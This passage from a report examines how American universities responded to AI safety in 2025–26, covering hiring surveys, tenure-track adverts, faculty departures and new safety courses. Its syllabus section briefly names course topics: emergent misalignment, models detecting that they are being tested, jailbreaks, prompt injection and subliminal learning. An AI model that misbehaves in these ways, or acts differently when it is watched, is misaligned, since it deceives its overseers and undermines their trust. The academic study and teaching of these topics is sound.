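AI's share of posts reached its highest level since the series began, but the estimated number of AI posts fell slightly because there were fewer posts overall. This resembles the displacement that Jappe and Heinze describe. A new safety post had to compete with every other kind of AI post. The estimates assume that adverts without a stated subject, about a quarter of the posts in 2024, are spread across subjects in the same proportions as the rest.

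The cuts had little to do with AI. The Computing Research Association (CRA, 2025) surveyed its member departments in March 2025 about how uncertainty over federal research money was affecting hiring. Of the 134 leaders who replied, 90% had begun a faculty search that academic year, but some reported pauses and freezes. By January 2026, a follow-up survey had found that the responding departments had at least 27% fewer open posts than a year earlier.

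The *Taulbee Survey 2025*, CRA's yearly survey of computing departments in the United States and Canada that award doctorates, doesn't break down faculty by research field either, so it doesn't show how many work on safety. One chapter, *Faculty Growth & Attrition*, follows 89 departments over time. They had 20% more assistant professors in 2025 than in 2020, but 6.6% fewer than in 2024. The numbers of associate and full professors also fell that year, the first time since at least 2020 that all three ranks shrank together.

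Departments tried to fill 388 assistant professorships in 2025 and filled 303. The most common reason given for a failed search, in 46% of the replies about unfilled posts, was that candidates had turned down the offer. A department could therefore advertise for an AI safety post and still have nobody to teach the subject a year later.

### What the adverts ask for

Four American universities advertised tenure-track posts close to AI safety, at least three of them in the 2025–26 season:

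- Johns Hopkins' *Tenure-Track Faculty 2025-2026* invited applications at all ranks and promised full consideration to anyone who applied by 1 December 2025. In what appears to be the same search, Johns Hopkins listed "Security and Safety of Autonomous Systems" among its areas.
- University of Arizona's *Assistant Professor, Artificial Intelligence (Tenure Track)* (2025), posted on 8 November, offered several posts in AI-driven cybersecurity or in the trustworthiness, explainability or fairness of AI.
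- Stony Brook University's *Assistant/Associate Professor* had "Trustworthy AI in the era of Large Language models" in its title and a start date of autumn 2026.
- University of Georgia's *Hiring Tenure-Track Assistant Professor Positions*, which has no date, offered one post with an emphasis on AI security and another on system security.

Georgia's AI security post fits the narrow definition of safety best, because it concerns protecting AI systems from attack. At Johns Hopkins, "safety" could refer to robots and vehicles or to newer software agents. Arizona's subjects mix the use of AI for cybersecurity with responsible AI. Stony Brook's title could cover almost any research on making language models dependable.

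The wording of university job advertisements lags behind that of conferences, where workshop titles had mostly stopped using "trustworthy" by the end of 2024. None of the four universities used "alignment", "reasoning" or "agents" as the heading for a post. Carnegie Mellon did advertise an "AI Safety" post, with a closing date of 21 November 2025, but it was a postdoctoral job. Universities can fund such temporary research posts from a single grant, which lets them respond to a new subject more quickly.

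These four adverts look more like a gradual spread of existing categories than a burst of hiring set off by reasoning models, but four are too few to show whether such posts are becoming more common. The labels can also mislead, since a department can hire an alignment researcher through an advert that says only "artificial intelligence", and someone appointed in trustworthy AI may spend their career on fairness.

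Where safety posts appear also depends on money. Johns Hopkins plans to add 150 engineering professors, including 80 in a new institute for data science and AI, and it hired 22 tenure-track AI professors in the year before the advert. A university growing this much can add safety posts without taking them from other fields, but most departments in the 2026 job market could not.

### Professors and graduates who leave for companies

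AI companies can also take researchers away from universities. If this were emptying computing departments, it should show in the reasons for departures. According to CRA, the departments that supplied figures lost 267 faculty members in 2025:

| Reason | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Retired | 105 | 39% |
| Took an academic job elsewhere | 101 | 38% |
| Took a non-academic job | 20 | 7.5% |
| Other reasons, including part-time work | 41 | 15% |

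The 20 people who took non-academic jobs came from 14 departments. CRA doesn't record how many joined AI companies or worked on safety. Even if all of them were AI researchers who joined AI companies, that would be fewer than one for every five of the 109 departments that reported.

This probably understates how strongly companies draw professors away. Professors who take leave, or who keep a university post while working for a company, may not be counted as losses. Even a few departures can matter a great deal in a young field, where one professor may supervise most of a university's safety researchers. The 2025 headcount lists New York University's alignment group, led by Sam Bowman, as having closed in 2024, but doesn't include a reason.

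Far more people leave universities when they finish their doctorates. CRA's *Doctoral Programs* reports that 61.4% of new computing PhDs with known jobs went into industry in 2025, up from 60.4% in 2020. Over those five years, the number of computer science doctorates rose by 50.6% in the departments that CRA follows, so the number of graduates entering industry must have grown by roughly half. These figures cover all companies, so they don't show how many graduates joined AI laboratories.

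New enrolments in computer science doctorates fell 15% in 2025, although applications had risen steeply since 2022. Unless a larger share of these students study safety, universities will train fewer safety researchers from this intake than from the previous one.

### Courses for credit

The best-documented new course is Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025), a graduate course on AI safety taught by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, which began on 4 September 2025. In *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, the head teaching assistant urged other universities to copy it. Harvard students were interested in the subject before the course began. Their AI Safety Student Team dates to 2022, according to the 2025 headcount.

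In *Call for suggestions*, Barak asked readers for ideas because he was still unsure what to include in the course. He announced it on 20 July in Windows on Theory's *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025), less than seven weeks before the first lecture. Harvard and MIT students had to submit homework to apply.

Harvard's course evaluation (2025) gives a course audience of 65, of whom 35 gave an overall rating. They rated the course 4.43 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.99 for the department. The evaluation lists the course as "Topics in Foundations of ML: AI Alignment and Safety", which suggests that Barak taught it under an existing course heading whose topics change. If so, he would not have needed the approval required for a new permanent course.

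Three other courses from the same term have public descriptions: UC San Diego's *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI (Fall 2025)* (2025), UMass Amherst's *Computer Science 692PA* (2025) and Boston University's *CS 391B* (2025). Stanford has taught a course on AI governance that is cross-listed in law, computer science, communication and political science. At Princeton, Peter Henderson taught an undergraduate course on AI, law and public policy in autumn 2024 and a graduate course on AI safety and alignment in spring 2025.

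| Course | Term | Level | Narrow safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton, AI Safety & Alignment | Spring 2025 | Graduate | Yes |
| Harvard, AI Safety | Autumn 2025 | Graduate | Yes |
| UC San Diego, Safety in Generative AI | Autumn 2025 | No level given | Yes, judging by its title |
| UMass Amherst, AI Safety, Privacy, Security | Autumn 2025 | Graduate seminar, apparently one credit | Partly |
| Boston University, Responsible AI | Autumn 2025 | Advanced undergraduate | No |
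| Stanford, AI governance | No date given | Several departments | Policy only |

The table shows that such courses exist and when universities taught them, but not how fast they are spreading. All six courses are American. Four date from the same autumn, partly because recent course pages are the easiest to find, as professors often overwrite last year's page or take it down. Only Harvard's course has a published class size.

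The courses vary widely in size and depth. The Massachusetts seminar met for an hour a week, and its three professors invited outside researchers to speak. A department needs few resources to add a seminar like this. San Diego's course needed more. Thinking Machines, an AI company, gave students access to Tinker, a tool for training models, and Yu-Xiang Wang, who taught the course, said this support helped make the hands-on homework possible. Limited access to models, which slowed academic research on o1‑preview, also limits the work professors can assign.

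### What changed in the syllabus

A fair comparison of teaching before and after reasoning models would follow one course through both periods. Harvard's course began in 2025, so it cannot provide that comparison, but Barak's early plan for it is a partial substitute. A professor could have drawn up almost the same list of topics in 2023. Barak wanted to cover malfunction, misuse, social upheaval, arms races, surveillance, bias, misalignment and loss of control, along with policy and lessons from aviation, drug safety and nuclear arms control.

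Students worked on newer material. LessWrong's *CS 2881r* (2025) collects their weekly posts, including one from September 2025 on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to misbehave in unrelated ways. The third week covered jailbreaks and prompt injection, and the sixth covered recursive self-improvement, the idea that AI systems could build better versions of themselves. Harvard's *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2025) lists the final projects, including one on subliminal learning, a recently discovered problem in which a model trained on another model's output picks up hidden traits, such as a liking for owls, from seemingly unrelated data.

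Readers who suggested papers for a course of this kind also chose very recent work, including METR's study of how quickly the length of tasks AI can complete is growing and research on whether models can tell when someone is testing them. Both are closer to agents and reasoning models than anything in Barak's outline.

So the framework dates from the chatbot period or earlier, while the examples are from the previous few months. This fits continued growth better than a new spurt. None of the six courses has agents or reasoning in its title. A new course on agents would be stronger evidence of a separate response, and a wider search might well find one.

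Teaching material has started to accumulate too. The Harvard course's website has a playlist of lectures, lecture notes and student projects, and the head teaching assistant wrote an article explaining the organisers' decisions for people planning similar courses elsewhere. Shared notes are easier to keep current than a printed textbook, which helps in a subject whose examples may be a few months old. Degrees change more slowly because a university has to commit to several years of teaching. For now, a student can take a safety course as part of an ordinary computing degree.

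### Why teaching moves before hiring

Barak's course went from announcement to first lecture in seven weeks. The Arizona posts, which the university advertised in November 2025, start in autumn 2026, about ten months later. That excludes the time a department needs to get funding and agree on a subject before it can advertise.

Wills collected his adverts between August and mid-November, the main part of the American hiring season, so the 2024 season had already begun when OpenAI released o1‑preview that September. Departments could first account for reasoning models in their autumn 2025 adverts, and those hires would start in autumn 2026.

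The usual career path adds to the delay. Of the new assistant professors in 2025 whose previous job CRA recorded, 38% came from a postdoc, 34% from another university and only 17% straight from a doctorate. A student who began a thesis on the safety of reasoning models in 2025 will probably not become a professor until after 2030. Until then, departments that want someone in the subject must hire people who moved into it from elsewhere.

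New professors hired in response to reasoning models therefore cannot have produced the rise in safety papers up to 2026. Those papers came from people who were already in universities and companies, or who were hired into posts that departments had planned earlier. In Jappe and Heinze's terms, most of any early response must have come from existing researchers changing subject.

The agent break-ins of July 2026 happened early enough that professors could add them to courses starting that September, and departments could mention agent security in their autumn job adverts. Anyone hired through those adverts will normally start in autumn 2027.
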